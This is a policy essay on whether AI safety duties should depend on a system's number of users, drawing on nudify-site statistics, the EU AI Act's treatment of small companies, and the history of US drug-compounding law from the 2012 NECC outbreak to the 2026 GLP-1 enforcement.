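ISD found 181 websites that turn uploaded pictures of real people into sexualised images. Together they drew about 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. The largest had over 9 million, and the other 180 averaged roughly 170,000 each. The total probably double-counts people who visited several sites, and not every visitor makes an image. Even this worldwide total is below the 45 million monthly EU users at which the Digital Services Act's stricter duties begin.

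Traffic figures vary with what researchers count. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports just over 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025, including 1.98 million to Clothoff. ISD's top ten received 161 million visits in three months, or about 54 million a month. ISD also counted face-swap tools and general image editors that lacked safeguards, which may explain much of the difference.

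Harm is less well documented than traffic. The Online News Association's *Exposing the scourge of AI nudifiers* cites a survey by the child-safety organisation Thorn in which 6% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said someone had targeted them with deepfake nudes. It also cites a UNICEF estimate that sexual deepfakes have victimised as many as 1.2 million children in 11 countries. The victims are increasingly private people. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) identified 24,105 fake sexual images and videos on 4chan and found that 55.8% of the people targeted were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. Some of that increase may reflect different sources, because the earlier studies covered dedicated nudify platforms and collections of models.

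None of these figures connects victims to a particular service, so nobody can yet compare the harm per user of small and large sites. Still, a rough calculation shows that user counts can be a very poor measure of harm. If 5,000 people each used a nudify site once a year to make an image of a different person without consent, there would be 5,000 victims, compared with the 1,500 people injured by the chatbot with 150 million users. The nudify site's victims aren't its users, so even a perfect user count would leave them out.

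Large services also cause this kind of harm. ISD cites the Tech Transparency Project's finding that apps capable of removing clothes from photographs were available in Google's and Apple's stores and had 705 million downloads in total. ISD also counted more than 428,000 posts between November 2025 and April 2026 that asked Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to change women's clothes or appearance. But large companies and nudify sites respond differently to pressure. After a public outcry, Grok's makers limited image generation to paying users on 9 January and added safeguards five days later. Many nudify sites have anonymous owners who route card payments through cryptocurrency firms and have no reputation to protect. Only two of the 163 sites that ISD could reach from the UK checked that users were adults, although UK law requires sites that host pornography to do so.

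A uniform duty will not do much by itself about owners like these, but their sites depend on bigger companies that regulators can find. Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* examined 85 nudify sites and found that Amazon and Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, while Google's sign-in worked on 53. ISD readily found nudify apps when it searched the app stores in March 2026, but by June the same searches returned none. The ban on the harmful product should apply to providers of any size, but much of the enforcement may fall to very large companies.

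Small companion apps, which offer a simulated friend or partner, are harder to assess. ISD is concerned that they combine personal attention, emotional manipulation and image generation, but it left them out of its count and gives no figures on harm. A companion app with 5,000 users may attract lonely people who talk to it for hours a day, so the number of users would understate its influence. That is a reason to measure hours of use and to study small apps, but it doesn't establish that they are more harmful per user than large ones.

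### What a small company owes its users

Two landlords use different chatbots to screen applicants. One chatbot has 5,000 users and the other has 150 million, and each wrongly rejects a tenant. Both tenants lose a home for the same bad reason. If the law required only the larger chatbot's company to test for this error, the tenant rejected by the smaller chatbot could fairly ask why a person's protection should depend on how many other people use the product.

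The fairness argument for uniform duties is that a company owes each person it affects a duty not to expose them to unreasonable risk, and that person's claim doesn't get weaker because few others share it. A government can add up harm across all users to decide where its inspectors will do the most good, but that total doesn't give people affected by a little-used system a reason to accept worse treatment.

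The usual reply is that safety always costs money, and nobody has a right to unlimited spending on their safety. Few of the small chatbot's users would pay $400 each for a test to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of injury. They might prefer a cheaper, slightly riskier chatbot, or want the money spent on something that would protect them better.

The reply works best for people who know the risk and get the benefit. Someone who chooses an experimental chatbot to plan holidays, after a clear warning, has little to complain about. The tenant never chose the landlord's software and may not know it exists. A thirteen-year-old whose classmate uploads her photograph to the nudify site gets no benefit from it. The developer's saving doesn't compensate people like these, and the argument for protecting them equally is much stronger.

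Companies can also protect people equally without spending equally. The first tenant can fairly ask for a similar risk of wrongful rejection, and a small company can provide that by building on a well-tested model or having a person review every rejection. Fairness and efficiency conflict mainly over fixed-cost duties that a small company can neither share nor replace. A government that believes in equal protection must then either accept that some small products will close or pay for the tests itself.

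### Thousands of harmless systems

The best objection to uniform duties is that most AI systems are harmless. An app that suggests recipes or sorts holiday photographs doesn't need an incident-reporting procedure. If 10,000 small companies each had to set up the quality management system that CEPS priced at €193,000 or more, they would spend at least €1.93 billion, nearly all of it wasted. Many would close, and the regulator would have 10,000 files to read, with little chance of spotting the few that mattered.

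That argument is decisive against giving every AI system the same duties, but weak against giving the same duties to every system with the same *hazard*, meaning what the system can do and the setting in which people use it. If only 10% of the 10,000 companies were in hazardous settings, in line with CEPS's assumption, the total cost would fall to €193 million. The company behind the recipe app would pay nothing, whether the app had 5,000 users or 150 million.

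Sorting by hazard has its own problems. A list of sensitive settings such as hiring and lending can miss a product that is dangerous anywhere, such as a nudify site, for which a prohibition works better than a duty to test. In the UK, creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult without consent has been a crime since 6 February 2026, regardless of how many people use the tool. The boundaries are also open to argument, since a company will naturally say that its tool only arranges applications and doesn't judge them. If companies classify themselves and nobody checks, the result may resemble the New York rule that hardly anyone visibly complied with.

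A narrower form of the objection still holds. Hiring is a hazardous setting, so a startup whose hiring tool has one customer still faces the full fixed cost. The tool could be better than the market leader's but never earn enough for the startup to prove that it is.

### How far the EU's high-risk rules ignore size

The AI Act's high-risk category is the clearest attempt to base duties on hazard. It covers AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, and AI for listed sensitive uses, including hiring, school admissions, credit scoring, public benefits, border control and policing. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep records, allow for human oversight and report serious incidents. Some systems with listed uses are exempt because they pose no significant risk, such as those that only perform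 a narrow procedural task, but systems that profile people are never exempt.

The list sets no minimum number of users. It includes the hiring tool with forty recruiters but not a chatbot that writes birthday poems for 150 million people. Scale matters only when the Commission considers adding a new kind of system to the list. It must then consider, among other factors, how widely people use such systems and how many people they could harm.

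Most of the Act's concessions to small companies reduce paperwork or fees. Small and medium-sized companies, which have fewer than 250 staff and limited revenue or assets, can use a simpler form for technical documentation. They also pay lower fees for conformity assessments and get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can develop a system under a regulator's guidance. Microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in revenue or assets, can also simplify parts of their quality management system. None of these concessions exempts companies from managing risks or reporting serious incidents. They are largely compatible with the tenant's claim to equal protection, provided companies using the simpler forms still have to look for the same faults.

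The penalties depart further from equal treatment. A large company that breaches the high-risk duties faces a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. For a small or medium-sized company, the maximum is the lower of the two. One with €5 million in revenue could be fined at most €150,000, which is less than CEPS's lowest estimate for setting up a quality management system. A company that cared only about money might risk the fine rather than comply. Regulators can also order a company to withdraw its system, which is probably the greater threat to one with a single product.

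These concessions depend on the size of the company, not on how many people its system affects. An eight-person company with modest revenue could sell a hiring tool that sorts a million applications a year and still qualify for the simplified quality system. A manufacturer with 3,000 staff that built a similar tool to fill a few dozen vacancies would have to meet the full requirements.

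## How drug law exempted small-batch pharmacies, and how the exemption failed

Since 1997, US drug law has exempted medicines that pharmacies prepare for individual patients from the rules for drug factories. Congress wanted to separate small-scale preparation from mass production, but it did not specify how many doses counted as mass production. In 2012, a Massachusetts pharmacy operating under these lighter rules shipped contaminated steroid injections to 23 states, and more than 60 people died.

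### Why each patient's medicine can't have its own approval

*Compounding* means mixing or altering ingredients to make a medicine for a particular patient. A pharmacist might leave out a dye the patient is allergic to, or turn a pill into a liquid for a child who can't swallow pills. Many compounded medicines are creams or capsules. Others go into a vein, an eye or the area around the spine, and these must be sterile because contamination can kill the patient.

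Compounding accounted for about 80% of US prescriptions in the 1950s, before factory-made drugs took over (Kim, *The Drug Quality and Security Act of 2013*, 2017). By 2013, the compounders' trade association put compounding's share of the market at 1–3%. Hospitals still depended on compounding. *Drug Compounding* (2013), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, cites a federal survey in which 92% of hospitals used sterile compounded drugs. Of those hospitals, 77% bought some from outside pharmacies, partly to get through shortages.

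A factory-made drug needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Congress introduced this requirement in 1938, after more than 100 people died from an antibacterial drug that a company had sold in a poisonous solvent without safety testing. Since 1962, the maker has also had to prove that the drug works. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cited an estimate in *Medical Center Pharmacy v. Mukasey* (2008) that the required trials can cost more than $800 million per drug. In 2013, the FDA's application fee was $51,520 for a generic copy and roughly $1 million to $2 million for a new drug.

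Approval is a fixed-cost duty, and a liquid made for one child has only one user. The benefit to that child could hardly justify even the smallest fee, and a clinical trial with one subject would prove little. If the law required approval anyway, pharmacists would stop making the liquid and the child would go without. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor made much the same argument for the Supreme Court majority in *Thompson v. Western States Medical Center* (2002). She wrote that pharmacists don't earn enough from small-scale compounding to pay for testing, so the government needs a line between drugs made on too small a scale to be tested and drugs sold on a large enough scale that they can and must be tested.

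That line differs slightly from the break-even number of users because it depends on whether sales can pay for the testing, while the break-even number depends on whether the testing prevents enough harm. Both lead to the same result for a medicine made for one child.

### The conditions that stood in for a size limit

The 1997 exemption is section 503A of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and a pharmacy that relies on it is a *503A pharmacy*. The Congressional Research Service's *Drug Compounding* explains that the exemption lifts three requirements for qualifying drugs: FDA approval, full directions for use on the label, and compliance with *current good manufacturing practice*, the quality rules for drug factories. 503A pharmacies also don't have to register with the FDA or report injuries to it.

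The argument for lifting the approval requirement applies less well to the quality rules. Some of the cost of meeting those rules is fixed, such as building a clean room, but a contaminated vial is just as dangerous to the patient who receives it whether the pharmacy made one vial or 10,000. Congress left the federal ban on adulterated drugs in place, and states could set their own standards. In a 2013 survey, 25 state regulators said they required pharmacies to follow the sterile-compounding chapter of the United States Pharmacopeia, a long-established set of drug standards.

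The exemption covered a drug only if a licensed pharmacist or doctor made it from acceptable ingredients. The drug also couldn't be one that had been taken off the market as unsafe or ineffective, or one the FDA had identified as too difficult to compound. Five further conditions limited scale indirectly.

| Condition | What the law counted as too much | What a regulator would need to see |
|---|---|---|
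| Prescription for an identified patient | Any dose without one, apart from advance batches | Prescription records |
| Batches made in advance | More than "limited quantities", based on past prescriptions | Production and prescription records |
| Copies of drugs already on sale | Copying "regularly or in inordinate amounts" | Production records |
| Promotion of particular drugs | Any advertising or solicitation | The advertisements |
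| Shipments out of state, if the state had no agreement with the FDA | More than 5% of the pharmacy's prescriptions | Sales records |

The exemption's only numerical limit capped out-of-state shipments at 5% of a pharmacy's prescriptions. A pharmacy that filled 1,000 prescriptions a year could send 50 out of state, while one that filled a million could send 50,000. Congress left it to the health secretary to define "inordinate amounts".

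The advertising ban was the only condition a regulator could check without seeing a pharmacy's records. Federal law restricts the FDA's access to the records of any pharmacy that follows state law and sells drugs on prescription in the ordinary way. A pharmacy could withhold its records by claiming this protection, and the FDA needed those records to show that the claim was false. FDA officials told GAO that they had to obtain 11 warrants to inspect compounders between 2002 and 2012, nearly half of the 25 they obtained for all the products the agency regulates.

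### How the exemption came apart in court

For about 50 years after 1938, the FDA left compounding to the states. By the early 1990s, it worried that some pharmacies were buying ingredients in bulk and making large batches before any prescription arrived. In a 1992 enforcement guide, it promised to leave traditional pharmacies alone but warned that it might act against those that operated like manufacturers. The guide listed nine warning signs, including commercial-scale equipment, wholesale selling and "inordinate amounts" sent out of state. Section 503A turned parts of this guide into law.

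A group of pharmacies soon challenged the advertising ban as a violation of free speech. The government defended the ban as "a fair proxy for actual or intended large-scale manufacturing", arguing that a pharmacist who makes one-off medicines has little reason to advertise a particular product. In April 2002, the Supreme Court struck the ban down by five votes to four. Justice O'Connor wrote for the majority that the government could have limited scale directly, such as by banning commercial-scale equipment or capping how much of any one drug a pharmacy sells in a given period, measured by volume, prescriptions, revenue or profit. Congress adopted no such cap in the following decade.

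The justices did not decide whether the rest of section 503A remained valid without the advertising ban. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, had already held that it did not, because Congress would not have granted the exemption without the ban. The FDA followed that ruling nationwide and went back to using guidance to direct enforcement. The new guidance, issued in May 2002, dropped advertising and out-of-state distribution from the earlier warning signs, as the Fifth Circuit later noted.

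Ten pharmacies then sued in Texas, arguing that compounded drugs needed no approval. In 2008, the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled that these drugs need approval unless they meet the conditions of section 503A. It also held that those conditions, apart from the advertising ban, were still valid.

The two appeals courts now contradicted each other, and the FDA regulated the same kind of pharmacy in three different ways. It applied its guide in the western states, section 503A in the three southern ones, and both everywhere else, including Massachusetts. The FDA's inspection powers were also unclear. *Fifth Circuit Vacates District Court "Second Inspection Ruling" in Compounding Pharmacy Case* (Karst, 2011) reports that the Fifth Circuit ruled the FDA had forfeited its argument that it could inspect pharmacy records to check compliance with section 503A.

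### The New England Compounding Center

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The Fungal Meningitis Outbreak* (2012), a staff memo for a congressional hearing, reconstructs what regulators knew about the New England Compounding Center (NECC). Massachusetts licensed NECC as a pharmacy in May 1998. Less than a year later, the state pharmacy board filed a complaint against Barry Cadden, NECC's managing pharmacist, for giving a practitioner blank prescription pads that referred to NECC. The board issued an informal reprimand.

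In March 2002, the FDA received reports that patients had reacted badly to spinal injections of an NECC steroid. When inspectors visited in April, Cadden told them that NECC filled only prescriptions for specific patients. He cooperated on the first day, but on the second he refused to hand over more records and challenged the FDA's authority to be there. The inspectors learned that he had left a batch of the steroid in a beaker under foil for days while he waited for test results. They also saw "very similar operational problems" to those at a California pharmacy. The year before, investigators had linked that pharmacy's version of the same steroid to five cases of meningitis, three of them fatal.

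In July 2002, two patients in Rochester, New York, developed meningitis-like symptoms after injections of methylprednisolone acetate, another NECC steroid and the drug that would cause the 2012 outbreak. Both patients recovered. The hospital found bacteria in vials from the same batch, and an FDA laboratory later found bacteria in 4 of 14 vials from a different batch. Cadden said NECC had recalled the drug, received 500 to 600 vials back and retested one of them.

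FDA and state officials met on 5 February 2003 and decided that NECC was a compounder rather than a manufacturer, and that the state was better placed to act. The FDA's lead investigator and her supervisor recommended stopping production until NECC could show that it made its products reliably. They wanted the FDA to seek a court order if the state was unwilling to act, but the FDA never did. In May, Cadden wrote to the FDA that the factory quality rules did not apply to NECC, "since we are a compounding pharmacy, not a manufacturer".

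The Massachusetts board did not propose a penalty until October 2004, when it sought a formal reprimand and three years' probation. NECC's lawyer replied that a reprimand could endanger the company's licences in 42 other states and destroy the business. In January 2006, the board settled for one year of probation, which it suspended on condition that NECC fixed the problems an outside evaluator found. By June, the board had told Cadden that NECC had met the terms.

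NECC seemed to treat prescriptions as a formality. In April 2004, a Wisconsin pharmacist complained that an NECC representative had suggested ordering a cream in a staff member's name and had said that other institutions used a nurse's name. That September, Cadden told inspectors that he kept no stock of an unapproved surgical dye because he made it only on prescription, but they then found 189 vials of it in a drawer.

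The FDA waited until December 2006 to send a warning letter about these practices. Cadden denied the allegation about staff names, and the agency took almost two years to answer him. In its October 2008 reply, it threatened seizure or a court order and promised another inspection. The committee's staff found no later correspondence between the FDA and NECC until the outbreak, although Pharmaceutical Processing World reports that the agency kept receiving complaints about the company from 2007 to 2012.

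Colorado gave the final warning. It had ordered NECC in April 2011 to stop distributing drugs there unlawfully, but in July 2012 a state inspector found NECC products in a hospital and sent the Massachusetts board a report. The board's director forwarded the report to colleagues on 27 July but ordered no investigation. Three days later, the first of six patients at a Nashville clinic fell ill.

On 26 September, NECC recalled three batches of methylprednisolone acetate. It had shipped 17,676 doses, and more than 14,000 patients had already received an injection. NECC had shipped two of the batches before receiving their sterility results. Inspectors saw greenish-black matter in 83 of the 321 returned vials in one bin, and an FDA laboratory found contamination in all 50 vials it tested. Investigators also learned that NECC had sold so much under a pharmacy licence by accepting lists of patients'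 names from clinics instead of requiring a prescription for each patient.

In 2017, federal juries convicted Cadden and Glenn Chin, who compounded drugs in one of NECC's clean rooms, of racketeering and mail fraud. Neither jury convicted on the murder allegations.

Published counts of the outbreak's illnesses and deaths differ mainly because they come from different dates. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had counted 438 illnesses and 32 deaths by 9 November 2012, and 749 illnesses and 61 deaths by the following July. Its final figures are 753 and 64. FDA's *Compounding Laws and Policies* rounds these to more than 750 infections and more than 60 deaths, in 20 states. Kim also reports 64 deaths, but more than 800 people affected across 23 states, citing a Newsweek article. The drug was shipped to 23 states, so Kim's state count probably confuses shipments with illnesses.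 The higher number of people may include some who did not meet the CDC's case definition. By the CDC's count, about one in 19 people who received an injection fell ill, and about one in 12 of those who fell ill died.

### Dirty rooms, disguised scale and divided oversight

NECC's size explains why so many people fell ill, but not why the vials were contaminated. The company turned off the air conditioning in its clean rooms at night and had no evidence that its steriliser worked. From January to September 2012, its own tests found too much bacteria and mould in those rooms, but it did not investigate.

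These practices would be dangerous at any volume. If a pharmacy with the same problems treated ten patients a year, and one in 19 fell ill as in the outbreak, it would cause about one illness every two years. That is too few to be called an outbreak, and perhaps too few for anyone to trace to the pharmacy. But Massachusetts didn't allow even a small pharmacy to work this way, because state law required pharmacists to follow the Pharmacopeia's standards. This was close to a uniform duty of sterility, and the state's pharmacy board failed to enforce it.

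Other compounders also hurt people. In 2002, a South Carolina pharmacy's methylprednisolone acetate caused an outbreak of fungal meningitis that killed two. The Pew Charitable Trusts, cited by the Congressional Research Service, counted more than 25 actual or potential compounding errors linked to 1,049 adverse events between 2001 and 2013. If about 750 of those events came from NECC, the other errors account for roughly 300. The true total is probably higher, since 503A pharmacies don't have to report injuries. These figures don't show whether compounded drugs were riskier per dose than factory-made ones, because they don't include how many doses compounders sold.

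After the outbreak, the FDA inspected 31 pharmacies and recorded problems at 30 of them. The other was not making sterile drugs. The agency had chosen pharmacies with warning signs such as past complaints, so the result is weak evidence of how common bad practice was, but NECC was clearly not the only pharmacy with problems.

Scale turned bad practice into a national disaster. Contamination can spoil a whole batch, as the 50 tested vials suggest, so the size of the batch limits how many people one mistake can reach. A volume cap like the one O'Connor proposed would have made the outbreak much smaller, if anyone had enforced it. NECC never qualified for the exemption, as its defenders can fairly point out, because it sold drugs in bulk without valid prescriptions. But the case also shows that a prescription requirement is a poor limit on volume. A clinic could satisfy it on paper with a list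 of names, and the FDA had trouble getting access to the records.

State and federal regulators also failed to share what they knew. The Massachusetts board apparently never gave the FDA the outside evaluator's report on NECC. The FDA's Denver and New England offices discussed Colorado's concerns in May 2011 but do not appear to have told the board. Other states commonly relied on a pharmacy's home state to inspect it. Florida did not ask its licensed pharmacies whether they made sterile drugs until after the outbreak, when it learned that 946 did, about a third of them in other states. GAO also found that some compounders had voluntarily registered with the FDA and advertised themselves as "FDA-registered", which could lead states and buyers to assume, usually wrongly, that the FDA was inspecting them.

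People disagreed about whether the FDA had lacked the power or the will to act. The agency told Congress that its authority was unclear, and GAO agreed. RAPS (2013), a society for regulatory professionals, reported that members of the House committee, mostly Republicans, thought the FDA had all the authority it needed, even if using it would have been difficult. In April 2013, the committee's majority staff concluded that the agency had considered inspections and enforcement over the previous six years but had repeatedly delayed and finally cancelled them.

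The dates support much of the Republicans' case. The FDA decided to treat NECC as a compounder in February 2003, five years before the conflict between the appeals courts arose. At the time, the agency believed that section 503A was invalid and that every compounded drug therefore legally needed approval. That interpretation gave it more power over NECC, and its guide allowed it to act against any pharmacy that operated like a manufacturer.

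The law was unclear after 2008. FDA officials told GAO that they had to consider which court's rules applied before acting, and that this may have delayed warning letters. But unclear law doesn't fully explain the weak enforcement. Between 2002 and 2012, the FDA sent warning letters to at least 31 compounders and took no enforcement action against any of them. Its plan for 2012 provided the equivalent of two full-time inspectors for compounding pharmacies, when about 3,000 specialist pharmacies were making sterile drugs.

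In November 2013, Congress removed the advertising ban from section 503A, which ended the dispute over whether the rest of the section was valid. It also created a separate category, the *outsourcing facility*, for compounders that make sterile drugs in bulk.

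## The two-tier drug regime since 2013 and what it teaches about AI

After the 2012 outbreak, Congress added section 503B to the drug law. It lets a compounder, called an outsourcing facility, make large batches without a prescription for each patient if it follows the quality rules for drug factories. A hospital can therefore stock syringes from an outsourcing facility before anyone needs them. Congress kept the lighter rules for 503A pharmacies and let each company choose which set of rules to follow.

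### What outsourcing facilities gain and owe

An outsourcing facility doesn't need FDA approval for its drugs. But it must report certain injuries to the FDA, and the agency inspects it on a schedule based on risk, according to FDA's *List of Bulk Drug Substances for Which There Is a Clinical Need* (2026). Twice a year, the facility also reports which drugs it has made and how many units of each. The 2013 law set the yearly fee at $15,000 before adjustments, with a two-thirds discount for facilities that sell no more than $1 million a year.

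| | 503A pharmacy | Outsourcing facility |
|---|---|---|
| Needs FDA approval for each drug | No | No |
| Must meet factory quality rules | No | Yes |
| Needs a prescription for each patient | Yes | No |
| Must report injuries to the FDA | No | Yes |
| Must report how much it makes | No | Yes |

However large a pharmacy grows, it becomes an outsourcing facility only if it registers as one. If it stays a pharmacy and breaks the conditions of section 503A, it loses its exemption and is selling unapproved drugs, but the FDA has to discover this before it can act. In the regime's first decade, the FDA's register always listed fewer than 100 outsourcing facilities, while about 3,000 specialist pharmacies were making sterile drugs at the time of the outbreak. Many of those pharmacies served one patient at a time, so the gap doesn't show how many avoided the stricter rules.

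Registration is most useful to companies that sell to hospitals, which want to keep drugs in stock. A company that posts drugs to patients at home gains much less, because it can get a prescription for each patient. In 1997, the prescription requirement limited volume somewhat, since a patient had to visit a doctor. Telehealth companies have since made prescriptions much easier to get by connecting patients with doctors online, and they have a pharmacy post the drug.

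The FDA inspected compounders far more often after 2013. By early 2018, it had made nearly 500 inspections and sent more than 180 warning letters, compared with at least 31 letters in the decade before the outbreak. The newer figures cover both kinds of compounder, and the agency tends to visit risky sites first, so they are weak evidence about a typical compounder.

Registration helps inspectors know where to look, but registered facilities have had serious problems too. In a warning letter to ProRx, an outsourcing facility, the FDA (2026) described serious deficiencies in its production of sterile drugs. Inspectors had given ProRx a list of problems on 19 September 2025, and less than four weeks later it recalled injections of two weight-loss drugs because it could not be sure they were sterile. Close Concerns' *FDA issues 30 warning letters to telehealth companies* describes a letter to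 another registered facility, GenoGenix, about nonsterile conditions and wrongly labelled ingredients.

A company can also operate under both sets of rules, because the law classifies each site separately. Empower, a compounder in Houston, registered one site as an outsourcing facility in 2016 and runs a pharmacy at another. On 2 April 2025, the FDA sent one warning letter to the outsourcing facility (FDA's *Empower Clinic Services, LLC dba Empower Pharma*, 2025) and another to the pharmacy (FDA's *Empower Clinic Services, LLC dba Empower Pharmacy*, 2025).

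### The shipment limit that the FDA doesn't enforce

Section 503A kept its 5% limit on prescriptions sent out of state. A state could replace that limit by signing a standard agreement with the FDA, under which it would investigate complaints about drugs shipped out of state and watch for pharmacies that shipped "inordinate amounts". The FDA first had to write the agreement and decide what "inordinate" meant.

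A 2015 draft set the line at 30%. After compounders objected, the FDA raised it to 50% in a 2018 draft and made it much weaker. A pharmacy that exceeded 50% could keep shipping, but its state would have to report the pharmacy to the FDA.

The FDA offered the final version of the agreement to states in October 2020, after more than 20 years of dialogue, according to FDA's *Memorandum of Understanding Addressing Certain Distributions of Compounded Drugs*. Several compounding pharmacies sued. In September 2021, a federal court applied a law that protects small businesses and sent the agreement back to the FDA, telling it either to certify that the agreement would not have a significant economic effect on them or to analyse that effect. The FDA chose to write a full regulation instead and suspended the agreement. In October 2022, it also put off enforcing the 5% limit, which was meant to tell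 small pharmacies from large ones, until that regulation takes effect. This was still its position in August 2026.

Even if the FDA enforced these limits, they would be a poor measure of size. A Texas pharmacy could sell to some 30 million people without shipping across a state line, while a small pharmacy in Rhode Island might exceed 5% by serving patients a few miles away. The FDA has a better reason to watch interstate shipments, which is that injuries are harder to trace when they occur in several states. If ten patients in ten states fall ill, each state may see only one case.

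### Four prescriptions a month

Section 503A bans copying commercial drugs "regularly or in inordinate amounts", but the FDA does not intend to act against a pharmacy that fills four or fewer prescriptions for a copy in a calendar month. The agency published this threshold in guidance in January 2018, although Foley & Lardner's *FDA Clarifies Policies for Pharmacy Compounders of GLP-1 Products* calls the FDA's statement of 1 April 2026 the first explicit account of the copying rule.

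A compounded drug counts as a copy if it has the same active ingredient as the commercial drug, in a similar or easily substitutable strength, and the patient could take the commercial drug in the same way. Adding a vitamin doesn't necessarily change this. A drug qualifies for an exception if the prescriber documents that a change to it makes a significant difference for a particular patient. The four-prescription limit applies only to copies, so a pharmacy may make any number of drugs that qualify for the exception.

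The limit is strict enough to prevent mass supply. If 3,000 pharmacies each filled four prescriptions a month for one copied drug, they would fill 12,000 a month in total. Novo Nordisk, which makes one of the leading weight-loss drugs, has estimated that about 1 million people take compounded versions, according to BioSpace's *FDA Sends 30 Warning Letters To Continue Clampdown on Compounded GLP-1s*. If each person needs one prescription a month, those pharmacies could supply only about 1% of them.

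This is much closer than the shipment limit to the cap Justice O'Connor suggested in 2002, because it counts prescriptions directly. But pharmacies don't report those counts to the FDA, and the policy isn't legally binding. A pharmacy that wants to sell 10,000 prescriptions a month can also get around it by arguing that its product isn't a copy.

### How a shortage created a mass market

The drugs at issue, called GLP-1 drugs after the gut hormone they imitate, reduce appetite and help control blood sugar. Novo Nordisk sells semaglutide as Ozempic and Wegovy, while Eli Lilly sells tirzepatide as Mounjaro and Zepbound. Demand exceeded supply, and both drugs were on the FDA's shortage list by the end of 2022.

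A shortage listing removes most of the barriers to copying. Outsourcing facilities may make a listed drug from bulk ingredients, and the FDA doesn't treat the drug as commercially available when applying the copying rule to pharmacies. Telehealth companies brought in customers, and compounders filled the orders. Survey data cited by Quartz (2026) suggest that in about 2024, compounding pharmacies supplied nearly one in three Americans taking a GLP-1 drug.

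The FDA declared the tirzepatide shortage over in December 2024 and the semaglutide shortage over in February 2025 (康, 2026, *美國食藥局警告藥局非法仿製 GLP-1 減重糖尿病藥恐損健康*). The agency gave compounders until the spring to stop making copies. By then, compounders had customers who wanted to continue treatment and good reason to find another legal basis for selling to them.

Many pharmacies justified compounding as personalisation, which can be a sound argument. A patient who vomits on one approved dose and regains weight on the dose below it might do best on a dose in between, which a pharmacy can prepare. Other patients are allergic to an ingredient in the commercial product. But a pharmacy that supplies thousands of patients with the same "personal" formula is mass-producing it.

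The FDA made that accusation against Empower's pharmacy on 18 September 2026. Two of the products it named combined tirzepatide with vitamin B3, and one combined semaglutide with vitamin B12. *The Vitamin Alibi* (Pitts, 2026) reports that inspectors found prescriptions that recorded no significant difference for the patient, and others that repeated the same justification for many patients. Pitts, a former FDA official, is a strong critic of the industry. CBS News' *Will an FDA crackdown curb access to cheaper GLP-1 weight-loss drugs?* quotes the charge that the pharmacy made copies in "inordinate amounts", the phrase from the 1997 law.

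In its warning letter to Empower, the FDA cited the sheer volume the pharmacy made and shipped as a reason to think the claimed differences were a pretext, according to *美FDA警示Empower Pharmacy複方用藥 503A藥局合規性受嚴格檢視* (康, 2026), which summarises a law firm's analysis. The FDA also objected to telehealth sites that gave doctors a preset menu of formulas. Contracts required the doctors to use independent judgement, but the FDA held that this didn't help if the software steered them to a predetermined choice. Empower may still dispute these findings, since a warning letter isn't a court judgment.

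Inspectors had visited the pharmacy from 3 to 14 November 2025, ten months before the letter. The pharmacy could keep selling in the meantime.

### The 2026 crackdown

The telehealth company Hims & Hers tested the limits most openly. In February 2026, it announced a compounded version of Novo Nordisk's new Wegovy pill at $49 a month. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary promised "swift action" against companies that mass-market copies. The health department's general counsel said he had referred the matter to the Justice Department, and Novo sued for patent infringement, according to BioSpace's *Hims & Hers’ Woes Compound as FDA Hits Company With Warning Letter*. (BioSpace's correction says the FDA document was a list of inspection findings, not a warning letter.) Hims & Hers withdrew the pill.

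On 20 February, the FDA sent warning letters to 30 telehealth companies, according to Fierce Healthcare's *FDA ramps up crackdown on GLP-1 drug compounding*. It sent 25 more in June. Some companies in the second group claimed to get their drugs from an "FDA-approved pharmacy", Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026) reports, though the FDA doesn't approve pharmacies. Both groups of letters were about what the companies told customers. These violations are easy to prove because anyone can read a website, whereas the FDA needs a pharmacy's records to show that the pharmacy makes too many copies.

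The agency then turned to outsourcing facilities. When a drug isn't in shortage, they can make it from bulk ingredients only if the FDA has listed the ingredient as meeting a "clinical need". At the end of April, the FDA proposed to leave semaglutide, tirzepatide and a related drug, liraglutide, off that list. The FDA finds a clinical need only when something about the approved drug makes it medically unsuitable for certain patients. A lower price or a more convenient form doesn't count. The agency took comments on the proposal until 30 June.

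The proposal had little immediate effect, because semaglutide and tirzepatide were already absent from both the clinical-need list and the shortage list. But under it, an outsourcing facility, which follows factory quality rules and reports injuries, could not make semaglutide from bulk ingredients for anyone. A 503A pharmacy, which does neither, could still make it for patients whose prescriptions record a significant difference. A company that owned both and wanted to stay in this market would have reason to use its pharmacy.

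In October, a decision about other drugs widened the same gap. HHS's *Enforcement Discretion Policy Regarding 503A Compounding Using Certain Peptide Bulk Drug Substances* (2026) says the department does not intend to act against pharmacies or doctors who compound certain unapproved peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Lupkin (2026), in *Trump administration will allow pharmacies to make popular peptides*, counts six of them and reports that small pharmacies may not be able to meet demand. The policy doesn't cover outsourcing facilities. The department says it may change course if a safety problem emerges, but the pharmacies covered by the policy don't have to report injuries to the FDA.

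### Cheaper drugs and weaker checks

The best argument for compounded GLP-1 drugs is that many patients can't afford the approved ones. Those can cost more than $1,000 a month without insurance or discounts, and Quartz reports that patents are likely to keep generic semaglutide off the US market until 2032. A patient who can't pay that much may realistically have to choose between a compounded drug and no drug. Obesity and diabetes are dangerous too, so a somewhat riskier product could still leave that patient better off. The FDA's clinical-need test doesn't count this benefit because price isn't part of the test.

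Compounding also helped maintain supply when manufacturers ran short. The FDA acknowledged this when it announced the first group of letters, saying that compounded drugs "can be important for overcoming shortages".

The price argument is weaker when it uses cash prices instead of list prices. When Hims & Hers advertised its $49 pill, Novo was selling the starting dose of the approved one to cash buyers for $149 a month. The saving was therefore about $100 a month, not the $950 calculated from the list price. Letting companies sell copies without paying for clinical trials also gives others less reason to fund the trials that show whether a new drug works. Pitts makes this point, as do the manufacturers, who also want to protect their sales.

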